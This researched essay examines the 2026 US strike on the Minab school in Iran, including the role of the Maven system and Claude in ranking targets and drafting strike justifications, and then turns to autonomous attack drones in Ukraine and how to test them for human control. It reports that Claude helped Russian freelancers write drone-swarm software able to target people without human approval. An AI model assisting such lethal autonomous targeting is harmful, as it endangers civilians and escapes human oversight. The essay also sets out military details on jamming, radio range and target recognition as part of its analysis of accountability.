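The Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, in southern Iran, stood on land that had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) used satellite images to date the wall between the school and the base to 2015, and the school's separate entrances to 2015 or early 2016. The school had its own website, according to Military Times. The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that some pupils were children of IRGC officers and others came from local families.

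Much of the rest comes from officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon inquiry. They spoke anonymously to Bloomberg, whose account appears in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. The officials described a series of smaller mistakes rather than one disastrous decision. Outsiders can't check what they said against the inquiry's report, and some of them may have reasons to spread the blame.

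The first mistake was in the Defense Intelligence Agency's (DIA) list of thousands of potential targets, where each entry has an agency responsible for updating it. A person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that the Minab entry was probably the job of either the DIA or the intelligence staff at Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters that runs American operations in the Middle East. Neither corrected it, and the school remained on the list as an IRGC facility.

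According to the Los Angeles Times, one analyst noticed the changes to the site and recorded them in 2019, but in a system that had no connection to the main targeting database. An American official told the Associated Press that the people who later developed the targets did not know the building was a school. Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator, complained in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the military had kept revalidating the site as a target in the meantime.

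The satellite pictures should have revealed the mistake as well. Targeting staff used seven-year-old imagery that did not show the school, according to a New York Times report cited in NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. But builders had apparently finished the dividing walls by 2017, and a commercial image from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch. A picture from 2019 should have shown them too, unless it was too coarse or nobody examined it closely.

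CNN's sources said senior commanders approved strikes despite warnings in Pentagon databases that some Iranian target records were old and needed review, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Two sources gave "expediency" as the reason and said the decision contributed directly to the school strike. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that analysts had first updated the records of mobile and more threatening targets, leaving fixed sites largely unverified. Prioritizing mobile targets was reasonable because launchers can move, but records of fixed sites can also become outdated when the military stops using a building.

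### Planning more than 1,000 strikes

Washington wanted an overwhelming opening attack. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. Berliner Zeitung's *Palantir-KI Maven*, summarising Bloomberg's findings, says that staff preparing for the attack had to do in a few days work that had previously taken weeks or months. In that time they reassessed and cleared more than 1,000 possible targets. Planners had also added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war, but nobody has publicly said whether the school was one of them.

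Some haste is unavoidable when an enemy is firing. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets is different, especially when the attacker has chosen to start the operation, NDTV reports. Suppose an analyst needs 30 minutes (an invented figure) to compare a recent satellite picture of a fixed site with the one on file. Checking 1,000 sites would take 500 hours, or about three working days for 20 analysts. The United States had decided when the war would begin, so it might have been able to wait that long, although the delay could have reduced the element of surprise.

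### What Maven and Claude did

The planners used the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system made by the American company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which Google worked on to help analysts search video. Google left in 2018 under pressure from employees who did not want to help the Pentagon, according to Defense One (2026). The system now combines more than 150 data inputs, and commanders and their staff use it for tasks ranging from choosing targets to assessing damage. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that Maven supported almost all of some 13,500 American strikes in Iran.

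The Washington Post reports that before the war, Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Minab site was entered under its old label, along with many others, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Staff used to spend hours preparing such lists and checking that they matched an operation's aims. Maven reduced much of that work to minutes, according to the officials in the Los Angeles Times.

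Maven included Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic. Military Times reports that Claude ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. No public evidence shows that Claude handled the Minab entry. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive has said he does not know whether or how the military used Claude to select targets in Iran. The company's terms forbid using Claude in fully autonomous weapons, but the ban does not cover a system that makes recommendations to human commanders. By March the Trump administration had called Anthropic's conditions a "supply chain risk" and begun to replace Claude, and Anthropic had sued.

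A draft justification would have been of little use here. If the record listed the building as a naval facility, the model would have generated a legal justification for attacking a naval facility. Someone would have had to look beyond the record to learn that children were using the building.

Critics of Maven often cite its poor accuracy. According to Military Times, Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Those figures are old, and they measure image recognition. No published account attributes the school strike to a failure of image recognition. The missiles hit the place that the planners meant to hit, and Maven could still have recommended that target even with perfect image recognition.

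The officials' more damaging claim is that some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It's unclear why. Palantir told Bloomberg that it wasn't responsible for the quality of the data or for detecting flaws in it, and that nothing showed Maven to be at fault. If both accounts are accurate, each side thought that checking the data was someone else's job. Assuming that data is sound because a system hasn't flagged a problem is a form of automation bias.

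### Three dozen people and a wrong assumption

The target then went through the usual human review. About three dozen people took part before the first missile launch, according to Berliner Zeitung, and staff documented every step. Lawyers checked that the target was lawful, and specialists estimated the likely civilian harm. The commander had to say whether there was enough intelligence and whether his forces had taken sufficient precautions, and the inquiry found that the answer to both was yes. But the reviewers relied heavily on the assumption that the site still belonged to the IRGC, and not all of them checked it themselves.

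Centcom's team for protecting civilians did not examine the Minab site. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine. They included mapping the civilians around a target and looking for less dangerous ways to attack it. Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff by about 90%, and Centcom's team had fallen from ten people to one. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the team did not review the site partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had decided not to involve it in planning.

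Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett (2026) argue in *From Promise to Peril* that Hegseth's reversal of civilian-harm policy has contributed to more civilian casualties. For Minab, the link is plausible but unproven, and the Los Angeles Times says it is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about the site. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that the military's list of protected sites, such as schools and hospitals, was known to be out of date. The center had been working to update it until the cuts stopped that work.

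### The morning of 28 February

Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 that Saturday, a school day. Teachers in Minab phoned parents and asked them to collect their children. Half an hour later, state media announced that schools across the country were closing. One father picked up his ten-year-old son and offered a lift to two young relatives, who said their own father was on his way. Ten minutes later he heard the explosions, a Minab resident told the Associated Press.

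The provincial governor put the strike at about 10:45, but a father told The Washington Post that he arrived at around 11:20 and was waiting outside when the school was hit. Officials cited by Bloomberg said that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the building and its grounds, while Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that three missiles struck the compound in rapid succession. Satellite images show damage to at least five buildings across the wider site.

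Estimates of the death toll also differ. Airwars (2026), a London group that investigates civilian harm, recorded at least 157 deaths, identifying 123 children and 34 adults by name, and gives 168 as the upper end of its range. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children, according to Straight Arrow News. In March, Iranian state media reported at least 175 deaths. Cohen's July report for CNN, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites Iranian state media for 168 children and 14 adults, whereas Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026) cites Iran's Press TV for 168 people in total, 123 of them children. Some reports may have mistaken the total death toll for the number of children killed. The Airwars count is the most reliable because it is based on individual names.

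### Who could have stopped it

A launch crew firing at coordinates had almost no chance of noticing the mistake. The commander who approved the target had a better chance, because he could have asked when someone had last looked at the site. If CNN's sources are right, the databases already contained a warning about this, and the commander or a member of his staff needed only to take it seriously. The analyst who spotted the changes in 2019, seven years before the strike, was best placed to catch the mistake but took no part in approving the strike.

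Former officials mostly blame people for the school strike in Iran. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared current satellite photos with older ones. That is a fair defence of the junior reviewers, but a much weaker one of commanders who had been warned that records were old. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Centcom officers had created the coordinates from outdated DIA data, and that investigators still did not know why nobody had double-checked the data.

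People had left the original error in the database for years, and Maven did not cause it. A former senior defence official told The Washington Post that he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list, since the United States had planned for a war with Iran for decades. A slower campaign without Maven might therefore have hit the school too, though more people would have had time to look at the site.

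Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that it is too narrow to ask whether AI misidentified the school, because such systems amplify existing failures and change the conditions in which people make judgements. The evidence from Minab fits this reasonably well. Maven moved a wrong entry to the top of a list without catching the error. It also helped planners approve targets faster than they checked the facts about them. But commanders chose that pace, and Maven did not require them to strike more than 1,000 targets in a day. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders have confused speed and scale with military victory.

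### Changes to Maven and to Centcom's procedures

Centcom, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the software, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg reporting. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Centcom has also added more publicly available information and strengthened its procedures for updating planned targets before anyone authorises a strike. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new checks had already caught some anomalies.

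These changes address the right weakness, because a school's website or a recent photograph is separate evidence and can expose an error that every official record repeats. Palantir added the checks within months, which suggests that the military could have had them before the war if someone had asked. But Maven still cannot correct the authoritative databases, so an old label may remain there and reappear in the next plan. And if commanders did set aside warnings in February to move faster, they could ignore Maven's warnings too.

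In March, within weeks of the strike, the Pentagon made Maven an official long-term programme and pushed for every branch of the armed forces to adopt it by September, Military Times reports. Centcom has refilled a handful of its civilian-protection posts, according to Straight Arrow News.

### Who has answered for the strike

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the strike on an Iranian school, according to officials who spoke to Bloomberg. Within a week, the military had completed the first two stages of its standard damage assessment, which also indicated that the United States was responsible. On 13 March, Hegseth announced an investigation led by a general from outside Centcom (Fox News, *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*). The general submitted a report in April, and Centcom has held it since. By contrast,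 after an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility in less than a month.

By early July nobody had ordered the third stage of the assessment, in which DIA analysts normally study all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for such a notable strike. An American official replied that the outside investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that Centcom needed more time because the failures went back years. That may explain some of the delay, but it doesn't explain why the Pentagon could not publish the unclassified summary that about two dozen Democratic senators had demanded.

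The government has publicly acknowledged only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on the IRGC base. President Trump said in June that he did not think the United States had done it. In July he accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake might have been involved, but predicted that nobody would ever be able to say what happened.

In September a fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in Minab and at a second site, Lamerd, the Hindustan Times reports. According to the mission, the school was clearly recognisable as civilian and showed no sign of military use. It concluded that the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence", which matters because an honest mistake about a target is not usually a war crime.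 The mission is not a court, and the American government rejects its assessment.

Human Rights Watch (2026) has called for prosecutions where appropriate. Karen Gibson, a former Centcom intelligence chief, said at a panel in March that "a commander somewhere will ultimately be held responsible", rather than a machine or a software engineer. By the end of November the military had not publicly named that commander. The argument that autonomous weapons leave nobody responsible was about machines that choose their own targets, but the public also does not know who should answer for this decision, in which about three dozen people took part.

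Iran says it has started legal proceedings in the United States and four European countries, according to Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. The cases face serious obstacles because courts generally refuse to judge a foreign state's military acts, and American law bars most claims against the US government over combat.

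## Weapons that attack after the link to the operator is cut

The officers who approved the strikes in Gaza and Iran could have taken longer to decide, but a drone operator at the front in Ukraine often can't. Human approval requires a link that carries pictures to the operator and orders back to the weapon, and enough time to use it. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls dependence on this link the critical weakness of today's uncrewed weapons. Jamming, hills, distance or the curvature of the Earth can cut the link, and most drones then crash or drift off course.

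### How operators lose the link or the time

A jammer drowns out the operator's signal with noise. Because radio signals weaken with the square of distance, a jammer near the target has a large advantage as the drone approaches. If the operator is 15 kilometres from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 500 metres from it, the jammer's signal is about 900 times stronger when it reaches the drone. (The figures in this example and the next two are illustrative.) The link is therefore most likely to fail during the final approach, just before the operator can see clearly whether the vehicle is a missile launcher or a grain lorry.

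Distance can have the same effect without any jamming. Over flat ground, the greatest distance in kilometres at which two antennas can reach each other is roughly

4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂),

where h₁ and h₂ are their heights in metres. If the operator's antenna is on a 5-metre mast, a drone flying at 100 metres stays in contact out to about 50 kilometres. At a height of 2 metres the range falls to about 15 kilometres, so a drone attacking something 20 kilometres away drops out of contact as it dives. A satellite or a second drone can relay the signal, but this costs more and gives the enemy another link to attack.

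Fast missiles leave little time for a person to approve each shot. Because of the Earth's curvature, a ship's radar 20 metres above the water first detects a missile skimming 5 metres above the waves at about 27 kilometres. A missile travelling at 900 metres per second covers that distance in 30 seconds. If six arrive together and one officer has to approve each shot, the officer has five seconds per missile, before allowing for the time an interceptor needs to reach it. Crews of guns like Phalanx therefore approve firing in advance.

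Drone swarms are slower but more numerous. CSIS counts roughly 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones in Russia's campaign against Ukrainian cities in October 2025, or about 170 a day. More operators could share the work of approving interceptions if the drones didn't all arrive at once, but adding operators wouldn't give a ship's crew more than 30 seconds.

### Three ways to divide the work between pilot and software

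Ukrainian and Russian forces use drones with very different degrees of autonomy.

| Arrangement | What the person has decided | What happens if the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| A pilot steers throughout | Which object to hit, and until the last moment whether to hit it | The drone crashes or drifts away |
| A pilot picks the target and software finishes the approach | Which object to hit | The drone continues towards that object, and nobody can call it off |
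| Software searches an area for a class of target | The area, the class of target and the time of launch | The drone continues its search and attacks whatever matches |

CSIS estimates that a single strike by a first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers using its camera, takes three to six people. They include someone to watch the sensor feeds, an engineer to prepare the explosive and a commander to decide on the attack.

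The Russian and Ukrainian armies now routinely use what soldiers call last-mile autonomy, in which a person chooses the target and software guides the drone to it after the link is cut, according to the Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. In November 2025, a Ukrainian drone lost its link and still hit the Russian tank that a person had chosen, according to McAuliffe's *Lethal algorithms*. The software typically guides the last 100 to 1,000 metres, which takes about 3 to 33 seconds at an assumed speed of 30 metres per second. A civilian could run into the drone's path in that time, but the military situation is unlikely to change.

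The software can follow a target without identifying it. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that the guidance software in Russia's cheap Molniya drone follows a moving shape that stands out from its background but does not classify it as a tank or any other vehicle. If the lock slipped from a tank to a passing car, the software presumably could not detect the error.

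In the third arrangement, no person has chosen a particular object to attack. CSIS thinks Russia has probably used such a weapon, the V2U, in combat. Examples that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 contained mobile-phone modems, which an operator could have used to stay in contact. Those recovered in October and November had no modem or other external link, but had a computer that could run image-recognition software.

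CSIS also reports that in May 2025 seven V2Us detected a concentration of vehicles and civilians, left their planned route, circled and then attacked. CSIS treats this as a decision by the group of drones, but V2Us still carried modems that summer, so an operator might have redirected them. Flight behaviour is weak evidence of who or what chose the target. CSIS itself doubts reports that another Russian munition, the Lancet, steered itself into fast boats, because Ukrainian specialists thought the manoeuvres in the video looked like a human pilot's.

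Experts disagree on whether fully autonomous weapons are already in use. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* reached the conclusion in its title after more than a dozen interviews with developers, soldiers and analysts. *Defining Autonomy* says both that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy" and that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Much of the confusion comes from the word "fully". A drone that can reliably plan and carry out a whole mission may not exist yet, but the legal definitions require much less. A crude drone that attacks the first thing resembling a fuel tank meets the Red Cross definition, even if it often misidentifies its target.

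### The test near Bakhmut

The claim that Ukrainian drones had killed people without human approval became public on 10 June 2026. It came from a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry, who told New Scientist about a test carried out two years earlier. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) summarises the New Scientist report, and Ars Technica also covered the story.

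The source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, founder of the drone company Aero Center, who spoke at a press event organised by the Ukrainian embassy. Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, a Ukrainian account of the New Scientist article, reports that ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to "Terminator mode", in which they were to destroy whatever their recognition software found in a set stretch of the front. The operators saw no video and could not intervene. The unit then sent piloted drones to inspect the area and found several dead soldiers and a destroyed lorry.

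There is no video of the attack itself. The later flights could show that people had died, but not what the software had recognised before each strike or whether a soldier was trying to surrender. They also could not easily show that the test caused every death, since this part of the front was heavily contested. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) traces the claim to Kokhanovskyy alone and notes that Kyiv has not confirmed it. McAuliffe questions whether the drones selected their own targets, because reports described them as pre-programmed.

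The date of the test is also uncertain. Small Wars Journal puts it around mid-2024. Glavcom says it took place two years earlier, during a Ukrainian counter-offensive, but Ukraine's main counter-offensive around Bakhmut was in 2023.

Kokhanovskyy sells drones, so he has a commercial interest in showing that they work. But he was describing something that government policy does not allow, and it seems unlikely that he would invent that at an embassy event. According to Glavcom, he said that the defence ministry's ban on full autonomy in the final stage of an attack had prevented wider use, and that officials were discussing with companies whether to relax it. An officer from a drone regiment that had no part in the test told New Scientist that his unit always keeps an operator in control. The test probably happened in some form, but the public record doesn't show exactly what the software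 chose.

### The attack on Zaporizhzhia

The evidence is better for the Russian attack of 6 July 2026. The New York Times reported on 24 August that the drone that killed three civilians near a petrol station had no human pilot. Its sources were Ukrainian commanders, drone specialists and the investigators who examined the wreckage.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists their reasons. About six drones flew in together without transmitting radio signals. They carried cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. Reporters photographed a Jetson Orin, a small computer made by the American company Nvidia, inside two drones that had failed to explode. Ukrainian officials said the computer was not encrypted, so specialists could read its terrain images and code, which they said listed the kinds of objects the drone had been trained to attack. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computer was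 its product, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*.

The code is the main evidence that the drone chose its own target, but press accounts give only the Ukrainian specialists' reading of it. The other findings are weaker evidence. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a drone without an antenna could be following a preset route. The terrain images would help a drone on a preset route too, and the computer could run many kinds of software. Meduza notes that the New York Times did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, and Rzeczpospolita says the two drones that reporters saw came from earlier attacks.

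The result of the attack doesn't settle the question either. The drone failed to clear a building next to the petrol station and hit its wall, so nobody could see what it would have struck. The propane tanks were probably the target, because the specialists found that object in the code.

As a party to the war, Ukraine has an interest in how the world sees this attack, but recovered hardware, readable code and the manufacturer's confirmation are much stronger evidence than one man's account. The drone probably had no contact with an operator, and it is fairly likely that software chose the aim point. McAuliffe calls the drone's autonomy partial because the people who launched it had chosen the petrol station.

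Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the New York Times that the Zaporizhzhia case was the first documented one in which a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killed civilians. Rzeczpospolita reports that her assessment depended on the findings being confirmed. But CSIS had already written that Russia kept using the V2U drone despite civilian casualties, so the Zaporizhzhia deaths may be only the first with named victims and a public investigation.

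Small Wars Journal warns that weapons without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, making violations harder to investigate and easier to deny. That was true near Bakhmut. In Zaporizhzhia, however, investigators could read the computers of drones that failed to explode, but only because the Russians had not encrypted them.

### The military case and what it supports

Ukrainian commanders have urgent reasons to want these weapons. The Cipher Brief reports that one brigade lost up to 70% of its drone operators in a week to Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit. Wounded soldiers may wait one to three days for evacuation, and many frontline units have only 50–60% of the people they should have. Herald Business' *Future wars will be fought between AI-powered autonomous drones* reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, defence minister until July 2026, argued that "robots and drones should fight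 wherever possible" because this saves soldiers' lives.

The best available figures for judging how far this justifies letting software choose the target are about last-mile guidance. Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* reports a CSIS estimate from March 2025 that such software raises the share of drones that hit from 10–20% to around 70–80%. At those rates, the average number of drones needed for a hit falls from between 5 and 10 to about 1.3. This roughly agrees with CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which states that one or two drones can now do what used to take eight or nine.

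A crew that makes one or two flights instead of eight needs fewer drones and spends less time in danger, and a person still picks every target. Ukraine has expanded last-mile guidance quickly. Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones* reports that AI-guided hits rose tenfold between January and September 2026.

Software that searches for targets on its own would let one person launch ten drones instead of flying one, which matters to an army short of pilots. The drones could also work where jamming begins so far from the target that a pilot would lose the video feed before finding anything to lock on to. Last-mile guidance doesn't help there, because a person has to see the target first. But no one has published hit rates for drones that search alone, so nobody outside the armed forces can compare the extra benefit with the extra mistakes.

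Protecting operators is a reason to use remote control as well as autonomy. The Cipher Brief describes Ukrainian ground robots that held frontline positions for 45 days in late 2025 while soldiers controlled them from safer places. In the near term, Ukraine aims to let operators fly drones from anywhere in the country. An autonomous drone doesn't need a pilot, but someone still has to prepare the explosive and launch the drone.

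### Keeping the operator connected

A fibre-optic drone unrolls a thin cable behind it as it flies. The cable carries video to the pilot and commands to the drone as light, so a radio jammer cannot interrupt them. The pilot keeps control until impact and can still turn the drone away.

According to CSIS, a long fibre-optic cable adds weight, leaves less room for explosives and shortens the flight. The cable can also snag or break. War Room (2025) reported that countermeasures were already in development. Even so, Ukraine is buying far more of these drones. Interfax-Ukraine's *Fedorov* (2026) quotes Fedorov as saying that contracts for fibre-optic and longer-range drones had already exceeded the 2025 total by 300%. He gave no separate figure for fibre-optic drones, but the increase is hard to reconcile with the idea that jamming leaves an army no alternative to autonomous weapons.

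Cables won't reach every target. The V2U can fly 40–60 kilometres, and an interceptor can't easily trail a cable while chasing another drone. For weapons that rely on radio, designers have to decide in advance whether the weapon will return, destroy itself or carry on when it loses the signal.

If a drone always abandons its attack when it loses the link to its operator, the enemy can protect a launcher that is firing at a city by jamming the drone. If the drone continues towards a launcher that the operator has already picked, the operator loses a few seconds of oversight. But if the drone starts its own search, the enemy's jamming has removed the human from the loop. An army could allow a drone to finish an approach but forbid it to begin a search. That rule would preserve most of the proven benefit of AI guidance, though the army would lose some targets behind heavy jamming.

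### What recognition software misses

A drone that searches alone also has to recognise its target. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that human pilots could see. He expected the software to improve.

Distance is one reason. A developer in Ukraine's National Guard explained that detection quickly becomes unreliable when the target covers only a few pixels. If a camera has a 60-degree field of view and produces images 640 pixels wide, a six-metre lorry directly ahead covers about 33 pixels at 100 metres but only about 7 at 500 metres. Software might notice an object that small, but seven pixels provide very little detail for telling a launcher from a lorry. Better cameras help, but they cost more, and single-use drones have to be cheap.

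Conditions also change after training. Snow can make familiar ground look different, and enemies can alter their equipment. After Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, a drone attack on Russian air bases in 2025, Russian crews put different paint and tyres on aircraft, which might confuse software that compares the planes with stored images, an analyst told Euromaidan Press.

Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, told Euromaidan Press that its software identifies Russian targets with more than 80% certainty. He expects the next version to match the best pilots. The 80% figure does not measure how often the software mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one. That error can kill a family in a van, so it is more serious than missing a tank and wasting a drone.

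The published criteria for Ukraine's September 2026 test of last-mile guidance did not include a measure of false matches. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it in two of three attempts. Six of seven manufacturers passed. A drone with a 50% chance of hitting on each attempt would pass such a test half the time. That may be good enough when a pilot has already chosen the vehicle, but the test does not show whether the same drone could safely search a road used by farmers.

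The problem is worse when the target is a person. The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026) describes a group of Russian freelancers who used Claude to help write software for a swarm of attack drones. Anthropic said the software could select targets, including a class called "person", and order a detonation without human involvement. A classifier sorted targets into "friendly" and "enemy". If those were its only categories, it had none for civilians. Anthropic blocked the accounts and could not verify the group's claim that Russian state bodies had paid for the work. No public evidence shows that anyone has used the software in combat.

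### An enemy that accepts no limits

Advocates of autonomous weapons often argue that restraint by one side gives the advantage to a less scrupulous enemy, and a British minister has made the same point. CSIS contends that Russia learns from every engagement with its autonomous drones and that the United States cannot keep pace by deliberating. According to Small Wars Journal, the first state to make fully autonomous strikes normal will put pressure on all the others to follow.

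The argument has some force, because requiring human approval can get an army's operators killed when their link fails and the enemy's drones keep flying. If autonomous weapons became much more effective, a country that refused them might lose a war it was right to fight.

An enemy's use of a weapon doesn't show that the weapon works well. McAuliffe says that drones with AI targeting or guidance appear to be a small share of the millions of drones both sides have used. The drone in Zaporizhzhia missed its target. According to Glavcom, Anthony King, a researcher at the University of Exeter, argues that human control remains more effective at this stage of the war. CSIS wants the United States to gain experience through controlled training and exercises, which an army could do without using a search weapon against people.

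Fedorov said that Ukraine was also testing drones in Crimea that select targets independently, Meduza reports, though there are no known deaths from those attacks. Officials in both countries can cite the other's tests as a reason to continue their own. Small Wars Journal warns that if one side fields swarms that attack without approval, the other will feel compelled to automate its defences, which increases the danger of accidental escalation.

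Copying an enemy weapon may also not be the best response to it. A supervised interceptor like Octopus, which attacks only drones, poses much less danger to civilians than a weapon that searches a town for soldiers, so an argument for the interceptor does not necessarily justify the other weapon.

Under Article 51 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which binds both Russia and Ukraine, violations by one side do not release the other from its duties towards civilians, including the duty to take precautions. If Russian soldiers disguised a launcher as a grain lorry, Ukrainian operators would still have to do everything feasible to check a lorry before attacking it. The article also forbids reprisal attacks on civilians.

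Under this rule, military need can justify having an autonomous weapon but can't excuse an unlawful attack with it. The rule doesn't forbid Ukraine to build such weapons, since no treaty yet bans them as a class. Castellanos-Jankiewicz observes that once jamming cuts the link, only what people did before launch remains relevant to their liability. An officer who expects jamming therefore has to make the checks and set the limits on area, time and target type before launch. If the officer can't learn enough beforehand to make the attack lawful, the officer can't launch the drone, even if the enemy would have launched one.

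## Building, testing and checking a weapon for human control

An officer can set only the limits that engineers have built into a weapon. If a drone has no timer, nobody can set it to stop searching after thirty minutes. A person's control over an attack therefore depends partly on decisions others made years earlier, and on the evidence they had at the time.

### Decisions from the first requirement to the last strike

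The table follows the drone that searches farmland for missile launchers.

| Stage | What a person decides | What evidence that person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Whether to use AI at all, and which choices to leave to people | How well the present method works, and where the drone will operate |
| Training data | Which pictures the software learns from | Where the pictures come from, and how many show local civilian vehicles |
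| Testing | Whether the error rate is low enough | Trials on unfamiliar vehicles and terrain, with real operators |
| Legal review | Whether the drone may enter service, and on what conditions | Test results, the intended use and the likely effects |
| User training | Who may operate it | Scores from exercises that include wrong recommendations |
| Mission rules | The area, duration, target type and number of strikes | Recent intelligence on civilians, weather and jamming |
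| Review after use | Whether to keep, change or withdraw it | Logs, video and reports from the ground |

JSP 936, the British Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), sets rules for many of these decisions. A project team must state where people will be involved in each intended use of a system and who is accountable for it, and must review both if the use changes. For riskier systems, the team should also record why it chose AI over existing technology. Recording the human role early gives testers a requirement to test. If the only requirement is that the drone must find launchers, nobody may ever measure whether an operator has time to reject a lorry that the drone has mistaken for one.

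Training data can introduce errors that no operator will see. In September 2026 the government invited British companies to train drone software on a Ukrainian database of more than six million detections, according to the Ministry of Defence's *British companies to access prized Ukraine data to develop AI drone swarms*. The announcement gives tanks, artillery and infantry as examples of the database's contents, but no civilian objects. Software trained on thousands of launchers but few grain lorries may be bad at telling them apart, so somebody has to count the examples of lorries in the data and collect more if there are too few.

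JSP 936 also requires teams to keep separate data for training the software, for the developers' own tests and for verification by a different team. If the same pictures appear in both the training and verification data, the software can score well by memorising them.

### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose testers show the drone 300 civilian lorries and it never mistakes one for a launcher. Its true error rate may still be above zero, because a rare error might not have come up. If the error rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For an error rate of 1%, that chance is

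0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049,

or about 5%. A worse drone would have been even less likely to pass. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is therefore about 1%.

Testers can estimate the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate with the rule of three, which puts it at roughly 3/n after n trials without a failure. The rule comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, where p is the probability of failure in each trial. When p is small, the left side is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, and since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, np must be about 3.

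| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

With only three trials, the shortcut is too inaccurate, so testers have to solve the equation exactly. A drone that hit its target on all three attempts in Ukraine's September test of last-mile guidance could miss more often than it hits, based on that evidence alone. One failure in 300 trials would raise the upper bound on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%.

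Even a 1% false-match rate may be too high. In the earlier example, the drone passed 90 civilian trucks during a four-hour search. At 1% per truck, it would make 0.9 false matches per search on average, and 300 trials without a false match can't rule out that rate.

The bound also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of use. If the 300 pictures show only ten different lorries, and the software always gives the same answer for the same lorry, the testers have in effect run only ten trials, and the bound is about 26%. If 20 of the 300 lorries stood in snow, the bound for snow is about 14%. If none did, the test does not measure performance in snow. JSP 936 deals with this by requiring teams to define the conditions a system is meant for and to test across them, including at their edges. Teams must also show that the system behaves safely outside those conditions.

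Simulation makes 30,000 trials practical, and the Geneva draft of December 2025 recommends realistic simulations. Stop Killer Robots (2026) warned delegates that such simulations can only indicate how simpler, deterministic weapons will behave. That seems too sweeping, because simulations can reveal many faults in complex software. But a simulator contains only what its makers thought to include, so 30,000 simulated runs without a failure don't justify a bound of 0.01% on the failure rate under real field conditions.

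All these trials measure the software alone. To find out how much an operator adds, testers have to plant wrong recommendations and count how many the operator rejects. By the same arithmetic, an operator who catches all 30 planted errors might still miss almost one in ten. Operators who know they are being watched will probably look harder, so the test is more informative if the errors are planted unannounced in routine exercises. JSP 936 requires projects to involve users in testing, including after engineers retrain the software, but it doesn't specify this kind of test.

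### How a weapons review works

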